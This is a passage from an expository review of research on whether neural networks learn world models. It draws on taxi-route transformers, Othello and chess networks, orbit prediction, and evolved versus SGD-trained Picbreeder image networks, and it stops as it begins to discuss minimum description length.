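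The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They used real streets wherever a route fitted them. When a route included a move that no real street allowed, they added a false street, placed so that as many of the following moves as possible made sense. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that passed over others. For comparison, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. So the network's errors were not random, but the map alone does not show what caused them.

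### Two tests for a state

The state of a ride is its current intersection and destination. Routes that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. Any two different states differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may take several moves to appear, as with positions 2 and 3 of the walker.

A model can do well on a test of single moves without knowing anything about the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, which each hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 keeps no record of the board, yet it picks a legal column in more than 99% of positions.

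Their compression test compares two routes that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after the first route, and the pair fails if any move in them has a probability of 1% or less after the second route. Their distinction test compares routes to two different states, using the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that match real differences between the states.

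| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The random-walk network may treat most continuations alike after both routes despite its compression score of 0.50. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail at least once in 30 tries.

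The low distinction scores of the other two networks are hard to interpret for a different reason. A driver who always takes the shortest path never turns away from the destination, so a perfect predictor of such drivers would give most legal turns a probability of zero, and the test would count this as a failure to learn the streets. The detours are a fairer test because the network only has to produce a legal move. But a route with a detour is unlike anything in the shortest-path data, so training never rewarded the network for handling one.

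This also suggests why random walks helped. A random walker reaches each intersection by many routes and takes good and bad turns alike, so the data show which moves are legal at each one. The random-walk network was also much larger than the shortest-path network and had about 40 times as much data. But the kind of route seems to matter most, because the network trained on altered distances did no better than the shortest-path network, even though it was as large as the random-walk network and had over a third as much data.

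Othello shows the same contrast. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the copy trained on championship games scored 0.00. With 10% of moves replaced at random, the first copy made only legal moves in 97% of games, and the second in 5%. Researchers also found the clearest internal representation of the board in the copy trained on random games.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a version of the tests on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually gave conflicting answers about whether some further clue could be true, and it scored only 0.21 on compression.

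### A network that loses its place

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the inside of the random-walk network and found this conclusion wrong for that network. They averaged its activations at each intersection and used the averages to identify the taxi's position on new routes. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Probes could also predict which intersection a given move leads to, and were right for 89% of streets at intersections left out of the probes' training.

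To test whether the network uses this map, they picked situations in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They then edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network output the move that was right for the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

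Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to the network's difficulty locating the taxi on the map. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so interference from another intersection can outweigh a weak signal for the right one. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. These conditions held for only 0.1% of positions in training but for 5.4% in a test like the one used to reconstruct the map, where the destinations were much farther away. Adversarial detours, which force the network's least likely legal move, put the taxi in the same unfamiliar situation.

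They also found that the compression test measures something besides whether the network recognizes a state. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked, the activations showed the correct shared intersection after both routes, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17 because the longer continuations were harder to get right.

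Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's signal for the correct intersection after every move, which should fix its errors if they come only from losing its place. Legal routes on the map test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with adversarial detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The edit therefore removed about two thirds of the failures on the first test, but only a quarter on the second and a third of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 on the last. It may not have removed all the interference, or some of the remaining errors may have another cause.

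Short training also seems to have contributed. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary next-token training, it scored 0.65 on compression and gave valid routes 85% of the time when three quarters of its moves were replaced at random. Training it to also predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

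Despite the reply, the original conclusion still looks right for the two networks trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. Both networks encoded the direction of the destination, which is enough to head the right way but not to determine which streets are there.

### Opponents that look for mistakes

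Random detours may also be too easy a test. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested 24 chess networks against an opponent that follows the rules but always picks the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest sets of games chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Against this opponent, all 24 networks made an illegal move in at least one game, and one trained on 10 million random games did so in 97% of its games.

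A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more reliable, making an illegal move in just under 40% of games, but its failure rate rose to 86% when the games began with 30 random moves by each player. The lower rate appears to contradict the taxi and Othello results, where random data worked better. Balogh and Jelasity think the moves of a network trained on sensible games bring play back to familiar positions, which hides what the network has not learned. Many of their networks also became unreliable as soon as a game ran longer than any in training, although the rules do not depend on a game's length.

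The experiments showed little connection between the board a probe could read and the moves the networks chose. In games with moves picked to confuse the probe, the networks made relatively few illegal moves. For 86% of the illegal moves made by the network trained on 10 million random games, the probe's board showed that the move was illegal, so in those cases the network had the relevant information but did not act on it. However, the probes read only the last layer, and the board could still affect the choice of move in earlier layers, as it does in Othello-GPT.

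### Learning from a hundred random labels

The taxi tests evaluate a network on the task it was trained for. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues instead tested how a trained network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. They call this method an inductive bias probe, though unlike ordinary probes, it does not read the network's activations.

They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so all records leading to the same state share a label. They then fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on 100 labelled records and collect its answers for other records. They repeat this 100 times with new labels, starting from the original network each time. A state whose label the network has not seen has no right answer, so they compare the network's answers with one another.

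Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's answer for record x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The two scores, averaged over tasks, are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes between states. Suppose a network trained on the walker gives these answers in four tasks:

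| Record | Position | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R R L L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R R | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two records lead to the same position and get the same answer in three tasks out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. The other five pairs lead to different positions, and their answers match in 10 of the 20 comparisons over four tasks, so D-IB is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. That is as good as one can expect, because the random labels of two states agree half the time.

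But the average obscures the fact that R and R R get the same answer in every task, as if positions 2 and 3 were the same. D-IB is 0 for this pair and 1 − 6/16, or about 0.63, for the other four.

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network on their version of the walker, rescaling both scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. With five positions, every network's most likely move was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high for walkers with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew, with the transformer consistently behind.

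On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 after fine-tuning on the same labels. By this measure, learning to predict 20 million games did not make the network more likely to give answers that depend on the board.

### Grouping by legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were merging states with the same legal next moves. To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states that allow the same moves and pairs that don't. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second. All five kinds of network showed such a gap on both Othello and the walker. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true ones.

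Boards with the same legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways, which could produce some of this gap. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 share their legal moves and are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that tracked the position exactly but produced similar outputs for neighbouring positions would show the same pattern.

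Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in their taxi network, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar activations. But the network could still tell the intersections apart. The grouping also helps, because a network that confuses two intersections in the same group will still make a legal move. In a smaller network they followed through training, the groups appeared first and the individual intersections became distinguishable later. So grouping by legal moves does not by itself show that a network has failed to learn the full state.

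### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this with a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two bodies and their distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would arrive at something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999.

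That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets move little between observations. Judging by the errors the study reports, repeating the last position as the prediction would give an R² of about 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and its predictions stayed accurate 100 steps ahead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output forces. In the first test, they used orbits from our solar system and gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they described the forces the network predicted using symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple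 method that received the true masses, distances and velocities as input led to Newton's law every time.

The result shows that the network's predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. It does not establish Vafa and colleagues' interpretation that the network builds a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a formula search can easily return a different formula each time if the predictions follow no simple formula.

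Another objection, which weakens the result but does not overturn it, is that the task depended on each planet's mass, which the orbits barely reveal. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but planets in the training data had at most 1/500 of their star's mass, so their own masses hardly affected their paths. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the network the correct force at two points in each test system. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass no longer mattered, but the predictions were still poor. In another experiment, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal the ratio of their masses, and the formula was again wrong.

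They also gave three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a list of positions with ten of the force values filled in. They did not tell the models that the values were forces, and most of the models' estimates of the missing values were poor.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure partly on how the network received its numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, with random starting activations. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the tokens using a weighted sum with an R² of only about 0.86. Over a range of 100 astronomical units, this means a typical error of about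 11 units, more than the distance from Saturn to the sun.

In a simpler task, they measured how the quality of this internal map depends on the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

If the number of intervals doubles, the network thus needs about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker", since a network cannot compute a force without distances. But a weighted sum can detect only one kind of map. For example, networks that learn modular addition place numbers on circles, and a weighted sum would recover those numbers poorly. The orbit network predicted positions precisely, so it may have stored them in a form that this test could not detect.

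Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their networks the coordinates as numbers. Small errors then built up as a network predicted one position after another, and the predicted path sometimes ran into the sun. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the predictions much more stable. With the best amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens at every amount of data tested.

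Even then, a network that could see the last 100 positions did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues reasoned that Newton's law needs only the two latest positions. For a short time step Δ and a star of mass M at the origin, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − GMΔ² r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. For example, suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δ = 0.2, has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The star pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

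When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, they could read the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the network given 100 positions. They could read the shape and orientation of the ellipse better from the 100-position network, with an R² of about 0.998 compared with about 0.9 for the two-position network. The 100-position network also predicted better many steps ahead, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

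The two-position window works partly because Liu and colleagues simplified the data by giving every orbit the same value of GM. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, and a network needs at least three positions to infer the mass from how strongly the path bends. The study shows that a transformer can learn to compute gravity when the law is the same in every example and little other information is available, but it does not show that the same change would have fixed the original network.

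### Is an ellipse a surface statistic?

An ellipse is more than a correlation between observed positions. Its size, shape and orientation never appear in the input, so a network has to infer them from a series of points. In these data, the ellipse, the planet's current place on it and the direction of travel together determine the whole future path. The planet's position and velocity, the variables used in Newton's law, also determine that path, and each description can be calculated from the other. A network that encodes the ellipse therefore represents the state of the process, but in different variables from Newton's law.

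This does not show that the network has learned the law. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse and that description would fail, but Newton's equation would still work once the star's pull was added. The training data contain no such event, so they provide no basis for choosing between the two descriptions. Preferring the ellipse was the better choice on the data Liu and colleagues tested. They expect the force-based network to cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

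In the terms used for the walker, Kepler's model is a world model that holds only under limited conditions. It is closer to the generating process than a table of recent positions, but further than a network that could handle a second star.

### Is fine-tuning a fair test?

Vafa and colleagues tested what their network predicted after fine-tuning. They did not look for forces in its activations, although Liu and colleagues describe the result as a failure to represent gravity internally. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test on their own networks. The two-position network would probably pass, because a force that can be computed as a weighted sum of activations should be easy to learn as a new output. Nobody has shown this yet, and finding the force in a new network does not invalidate the earlier finding that the old network failed to transfer.

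A network can also represent the state and use it for its original task, yet fail to generalize from a few new examples based on that state. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way lowers the error on the new examples, and many different features can fit only 100 random labels. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes the moves it predicts, so similar networks can depend on the board when predicting moves and still show no tendency to rely on it when learning random labels.

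The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 labelled records, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting the state and 0.36 for distinguishing states, because it gave similar answers for nearly all records. With 500 records it scored 0.58 and 0.85, because it gave different answers even for records that led to the same board. A single pair of scores is hard to interpret without knowing how the scores of a network that uses the board would change over the same range of data.

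The same network transferred well to more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to say which player had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no previous training on Othello. It also did better on questions about the top half and the edges of the board. Its training on moves had taught it something useful about the board that the test with random labels did not detect.

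Testing with random labels still has advantages. It tests networks the way people use large pretrained ones, by adapting them to new tasks with limited data. It also does not depend on how a network encodes the state, so it avoids the confusion between "black" and "mine" that made the first linear probes of Othello-GPT misleading. Networks with better scores also tended to do better on the three questions about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, though these are rough because they come from only five kinds of network.

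A better test would check predictions and internal states in the same network. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale with 35 networks that had learned to predict and control a swinging pendulum. It compared their predictions with those of a memorizer, which looks up the most similar stored situation and repeats what happened next. The networks predicted significantly better than the memorizer ten steps ahead in six of seven training setups, but at 25 steps they were no better than predicting that the pendulum would not move.

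Francisco and colleagues then edited the networks' internal states and compared the effect with that of the same change in a simulator. On their scale, a network that did not respond to the edit would have an error of 1. Ten steps after the edit, the average error was between 1.3 and 1.6, which is worse than no response at all. The edits assumed a linear link between internal states and the pendulum, which may be wrong. They also used speeds outside the training data, so the networks may have modelled the pendulum correctly only at the speeds in that data.

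## Evolved and gradient-trained networks that draw the same picture

Probes, edits and transfer tests give only indirect evidence of how a network works, because nobody can examine a large network's behaviour on every input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) chose a task small enough to examine every input. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website had bred one by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and Kumar and colleagues trained the other with SGD to copy the finished picture. The two networks calculate the picture in very different ways.

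### Networks whose neurons are pictures

Each of these networks draws only one picture. Its inputs are a pixel's x and y coordinates, the pixel's distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a single neuron's activation at every pixel produces another picture, which shows that neuron's activation for every possible input. The skull likewise shows the network's output for every possible input, so Kumar and colleagues compare it to a language model's answers to all possible prompts, not to one image from an image generator.

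The neurons use several curves, some of which make regular patterns easy to represent. One is the bell-shaped curve 2e^(−x²) − 1, which gives 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. A pattern that depends on x only through this curve is the same on the left and the right. The distance input also makes symmetry possible, because any picture with perfect left-right symmetry depends only on y and the distance from the centre. A network could therefore draw such a picture while giving x no weight. The skull is slightly lopsided, so a network needs x to reproduce it, but only for small corrections.

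### How visitors bred the skull

The website Picbreeder ran from 2008 until around 2016. It showed a visitor 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network. The visitor picked one or more as parents, and the site randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next 15. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to breed from. The site set no target, so someone who started with an egg and noticed a variant that looked like a teapot could start breeding toward a teapot.

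Picbreeder used a version of NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an evolutionary method that changes a network's wiring as well as its weights. NEAT starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. A new neuron takes its input from what the network already computes, so a neuron that receives a symmetric pattern can easily produce another one. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before the skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth also came before anything skull-like.

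### The same skull from two networks

The evolved network has irregular wiring, with many connections that skip over other neurons. When Kumar and colleagues trained a network with this wiring by SGD from three different random starts, it got stuck every time without reproducing the skull. So they converted the evolved network to ordinary layers. Wherever a connection skipped a layer, they inserted a neuron that passes its input on unchanged. The converted network does exactly the same calculation as the original, so the layered architecture can represent the evolved solution.

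They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels. The trained network easily reproduced the skull.

The neuron images show how each network builds its picture. In the evolved network, the images are symmetric from the early layers onward. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron images, and different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The neuron images of the SGD-trained network look like a disorderly patchwork, with many fine patterns that look little like a skull. The left and right sides of these images do not match until the output, after 12 layers.

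Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed, a test they call a weight sweep. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another closed one eye. In the SGD-trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry.

They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder pictures, a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side without altering the rest of the apple. In the SGD-trained version, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. Networks built only from ReLUs were disorganized too, so the unusual activation functions do not explain the disorganization. Sheppard and colleagues, including two of the original authors, later repeated the butterfly comparison with the Adam optimizer and again found irregular, asymmetric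 neurons.

The evolved network is the process behind the data here, because it produced every colour in the training set. The network trained by SGD matched its output without learning how it calculated the colours, even though the architecture allowed for the same calculation. No test on the training inputs could have revealed this difference.

The networks are compared largely by eye. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, trying to show each network at its best, and also published the complete set. A numerical measure would make the contrast easier to check. According to Sheppard and colleagues, Kevin Xu's 2026 undergraduate thesis applied total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, to the activations of such networks. This should detect the fine patterns in the SGD-trained network, but it cannot detect missing symmetry, because a smooth blob on one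 side of the picture also has low total variation.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues propose that training a network toward a fixed objective, typically by SGD, tends to produce what they call a fractured entangled representation (FER). In an FER, the network represents one concept in several disconnected pieces (fractured), and concepts that should be independent affect one another (entangled). The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart.

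Suppose several networks draw exactly the same face, with each eye 0.3 from the vertical midline. A unified network could store 0.3 once and use it for both eyes, so changing it to 0.4 would move both outward. A fractured network might store −0.3 for the left eye and 0.3 for the right, so changing one number would move only one eye. If one of those numbers also affected the shape of the jaw, the representation would be entangled as well.

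The hypothesis predicts problems with generalization, creativity and continual learning. Generalization should be worse where training data are sparse, because the network may not apply a principle learned in one context to another. Creativity should be weaker because new examples of a thing usually keep most of its regularities. A new face, for instance, should still have two matching sides. Continual learning, in which a network keeps learning after its initial training, should become harder. If a network has one method of arithmetic for calculus and another for physics, improving the first does not improve the second.

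Kumar and colleagues infer these drawbacks mainly from the sweeps and did not train either skull network on a new task. A direct test would be to train both networks to draw the skull with its mouth open, or to draw a different skull, and compare how many steps each one takes. The result is hard to predict from the sweeps, because SGD changes many weights together in a direction that lowers the error, while a sweep changes one weight without regard to the error. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped propose the hypothesis, as evidence that Picbreeder networks are well suited to continual learning.

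### An old example from GPT-3

Kumar and colleagues argue that large models may have the same problem, citing a mistake by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In the printed example, it answered ten. They conclude that GPT-3 used different methods to add different kinds of object.

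That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model with a single method of addition would make the same mistake if it extracted the numbers less reliably from sentences about animals. Telling these explanations apart would require tracing the calculation inside the model, as researchers did for modular addition.

The example is also out of date, since GPT-4 answered such questions correctly for every kind of object that Kumar and colleagues tried. They suggest that GPT-4 may have unified its methods of addition, perhaps through something like grokking, or may have learned enough separate methods to cover all the common cases. The hypothesis is therefore difficult to test from behaviour alone, because consistent answers do not count against fracture, even though inconsistent answers count as evidence for it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural evidence becomes harder to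 find as models improve.

They also cite Othello-GPT's many local rules as a case of fracture. But its predictions depend on an internal representation of the board, so it may compute the board in a fractured way and still represent the result in a fairly unified way. Calling the whole network fractured or unified would hide this difference.

### Could the order be hidden?

The neuron images could make the SGD-trained network look more disorganized than it is. Suppose a layer represents a symmetric pattern S and a lopsided pattern A, but one neuron shows S + A and another shows S − A. Both images look lopsided, but the next layer can easily add the two activations to get 2S. Researchers found SGD-trained transformers' separate beliefs about five hidden processes by looking for such combinations of activations rather than inspecting single neurons.

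Kumar and colleagues checked this objection in two ways. They first used principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's neurons with the combinations that account for the most variation. The images of these combinations were slightly more orderly than those of the original neurons but still far from those of the evolved network. Principal component analysis is only one of many ways to combine neurons, and the combinations with the most variation need not be the most meaningful.

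They then repeated the sweeps in random directions, changing a whole column of a layer's weights at once, in randomly chosen proportions, rather than one weight. This has the same effect as mixing the neurons at random and then changing a single weight. The evolved network still produced recognizable variations, and the SGD-trained network still produced meaningless distortions.

This check makes it unlikely that the contrast comes only from looking at individual neurons. It is weaker evidence that the SGD-trained network has no orderly description, because a random direction would almost certainly mix any separate concepts the network had. A more direct test would search each layer for the most symmetric combination of its neurons. The test would need a baseline, because one of the network's inputs, the distance from the centre, is already symmetric.

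### What else differed besides SGD

The two procedures differ in more than how they change the weights. In Picbreeder, networks started tiny and gained structure over many generations, and people chose which pictures to keep without a fixed target. The SGD run trained a full-sized network from the start to minimize its error on a fixed target. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain the result.

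Kumar and colleagues say that SGD itself may not be at fault. They use "conventional SGD" to mean SGD applied to a fixed architecture with a single target, and they expect evolution toward a fixed target to cause fracture too. They cite a 2011 study in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder pictures without people guiding the search. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original ones. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between NEAT and SGD, although larger networks are not necessarily fractured.

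The order of learning may be another cause. The evolved skull inherited its symmetry from much earlier pictures, while SGD moved directly toward the finished skull and learned its two similar sides separately. Kumar and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus problems require some arithmetic before the model has learned a good general method for it, so the model may develop special shortcuts for those problems. The skull experiment does not test this plausible explanation, because the order of learning changed along with everything else. Sheppard and colleagues later obtained more regular neurons by adding a learned regularizer to gradient descent while keeping the same fixed target, so at least some of the improvement does not seem to require an evolutionary path.

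The weight sweeps also favour the evolved network for a reason unrelated to how well it represents skulls. Every generation on Picbreeder began with random changes to a network. A network whose picture was ruined by small changes would have produced few attractive offspring, so breeding favoured networks that could tolerate them. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a strength of Picbreeder, citing earlier work on how its networks became easier to evolve. But the sweeps therefore test the evolved network for a tolerance that its ancestors were selected for over many generations, while nothing in the SGD run rewarded that tolerance. A fairer comparison would include a network trained by SGD with random changes to its weights during training.

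The choice of target also favored the evolved network. That network produced the picture, so a compact way of drawing it was guaranteed to exist, and the network never had to fit a picture chosen by someone else. The SGD-trained network had to match every detail, including the accidental ones. Pictures from another source would make the comparison more balanced, though evolution toward a fixed target might fail to draw them at all.

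A single picture also contains little information about which of its parts belong together. The skull's mouth and eyes never change in the training data, so nothing identifies them as separate parts. The five processes in the transformer experiment, by contrast, varied independently from one sequence to the next. Kumar and colleagues agree that pictures with the mouth open and closed might help SGD, but find it remarkable that the evolved network separated the parts without them. But that network's ancestors had drawn many other pictures, and the people choosing among them knew what faces look like and how they move, so their choices may have supplied information that SGD never received.

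The training data also included every pixel in the picture, so the SGD-trained network never had to use the left side of the skull to predict the right. If Kumar and colleagues had left out most of the right side, a network that represented the symmetry would have had an advantage in predicting the missing pixels. In the experiment they ran, symmetric and asymmetric calculations could reach the same error.

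Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune, which found that orderly controls, such as separate weights for an apple's size and the angle of its stem, are common among Picbreeder networks. The evidence that SGD fails to find such controls is narrower, since it comes from only three pictures. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two, four or eight skulls, and eventually a vast number, to see whether it begins to represent what they have in common. They don't claim to know whether this would reduce fracture or produce more of it with a lower error.

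### Wiring and depth

The layered network that SGD trained also contained many connections that the evolved network did not use. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by keeping the evolved wiring, giving its connections new random weights, and training the network with Adam. Many of its neurons then showed symmetric patterns. The effect depended on the training settings, and training never reached the evolved solution, but part of the difference between the original networks evidently came from their wiring.

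Do and colleagues also tried to find a suitable wiring without copying it from an evolved network. They trained a fully connected network, compared the neuron images within each layer, and removed one neuron from each pair that looked too similar. They then retrained the remaining neurons and repeated the procedure. In one example, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons were clearer and more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods that left similar numbers of weights did not have this effect, so which connections remain seems to matter more than how many. Kumar and colleagues had mentioned pruning followed by retraining as a possible remedy, but warned that the smallest network able to draw a skull might have no separate control for its mouth.

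The improvement depended on the exact number of layers. With the skull, it appeared in networks with 12 layers but not in those with 11 or 13. An extra layer could in principle pass its input on unchanged, so this sensitivity must come from the solutions training reaches, not from what the deeper network can represent. The best depth varied from picture to picture. Do and colleagues could predict it roughly from how well the picture compresses, but they still had to search depths several layers above and below the prediction.

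Their numerical score is hard to interpret, so the neuron images are better evidence. They change each weight in turn and have an AI model judge the resulting picture. They define the score as the share of weights that can change while the picture still shows the same object. But they instruct the model to judge whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, for example because a part has appeared or disappeared. A weight with no visible effect would raise the score under the definition but lower it under the instructions.

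Their theoretical explanation also conflicts with their own formula. They argue that, in a network of exactly the right size, almost every low-error solution is well organized, so SGD has to find one. But the formula puts the share of well-organized solutions at no more than 0.3% for a task with three parts. In a small experiment with three stripe patterns, they found that SGD produced separate features most often when the network was just wide enough for the task. This supports the idea that spare capacity encourages fracture, but not their explanation of why.

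Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. Even pruning did not produce orderly features. This is discouraging for the hope that more examples will solve the problem, but it is not conclusive. The three objects have much less in common than a set of skulls would, and the result may also depend on having the right depth for each picture.

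### AI models as breeders

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), replacing its visitors with vision-language models, AI models that process both images and text. Akarsh Kumar, lead author of the skull comparison, was on the team. The models saw 15 pictures at a time, chose parents for 20 generations, then published one picture to a shared archive. Other models could continue from it, as people had on the original site.

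The models found recognizable objects but explored less widely than people did. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, then to a frog and finally to a car. A lineage bred by the models went from a car seat to a dashboard, then to a hood ornament and finally to a car. Without added randomness, the models' archives often contained dozens of slight variations on the same picture.

Earle and colleagues examined one network from these experiments, which drew a rough skull, by changing its weights one at a time. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull. This skull was much less fragile than the SGD-trained one in the earlier study. But unlike in the skull bred by people, they found no weight that cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. By this informal comparison, the new network fell between the other two.

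This suggests that a network can become tolerant of weight changes without people choosing its ancestors, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure was responsible. Earle and colleagues point out that their network also grew through NEAT, while the SGD-trained one had a fixed architecture, and that their skull differed from the original from the start. Their breeders also had some goals, since the instructions told them to evolve pictures of familiar real-world objects, though this is much less specific than asking for one particular skull.

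The two studies also selected their sweeps differently. Kumar and colleagues looked for examples that showed each network at its best, while Earle and colleagues displayed the weights that changed the most pixels. A weight that closes one eye changes only a small part of the picture, so the second method could have missed it.

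## Training with other objectives or without gradients

The skull comparison changed the search method, the target and the order of learning at once. Other experiments change one part of training at a time, which helps separate the effects of the objective, the regularizer and the gradient steps. On small artificial languages, networks keep exact rules that they lose under standard objectives if the objective also includes the size of the network. A regularizer that rewards compressible activations can make networks grok much sooner. Networks with random weights that happen to fit their training data do far better than chance on new data, although well-trained networks do better.

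### Counting the bits of a network

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description of it. For a neural network, this means minimizing

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits it takes to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number of bits it takes to write down the data with the help of the network's predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. |D:H| is therefore just the cross-entropy loss, added up over the training set. The new part is |H|.

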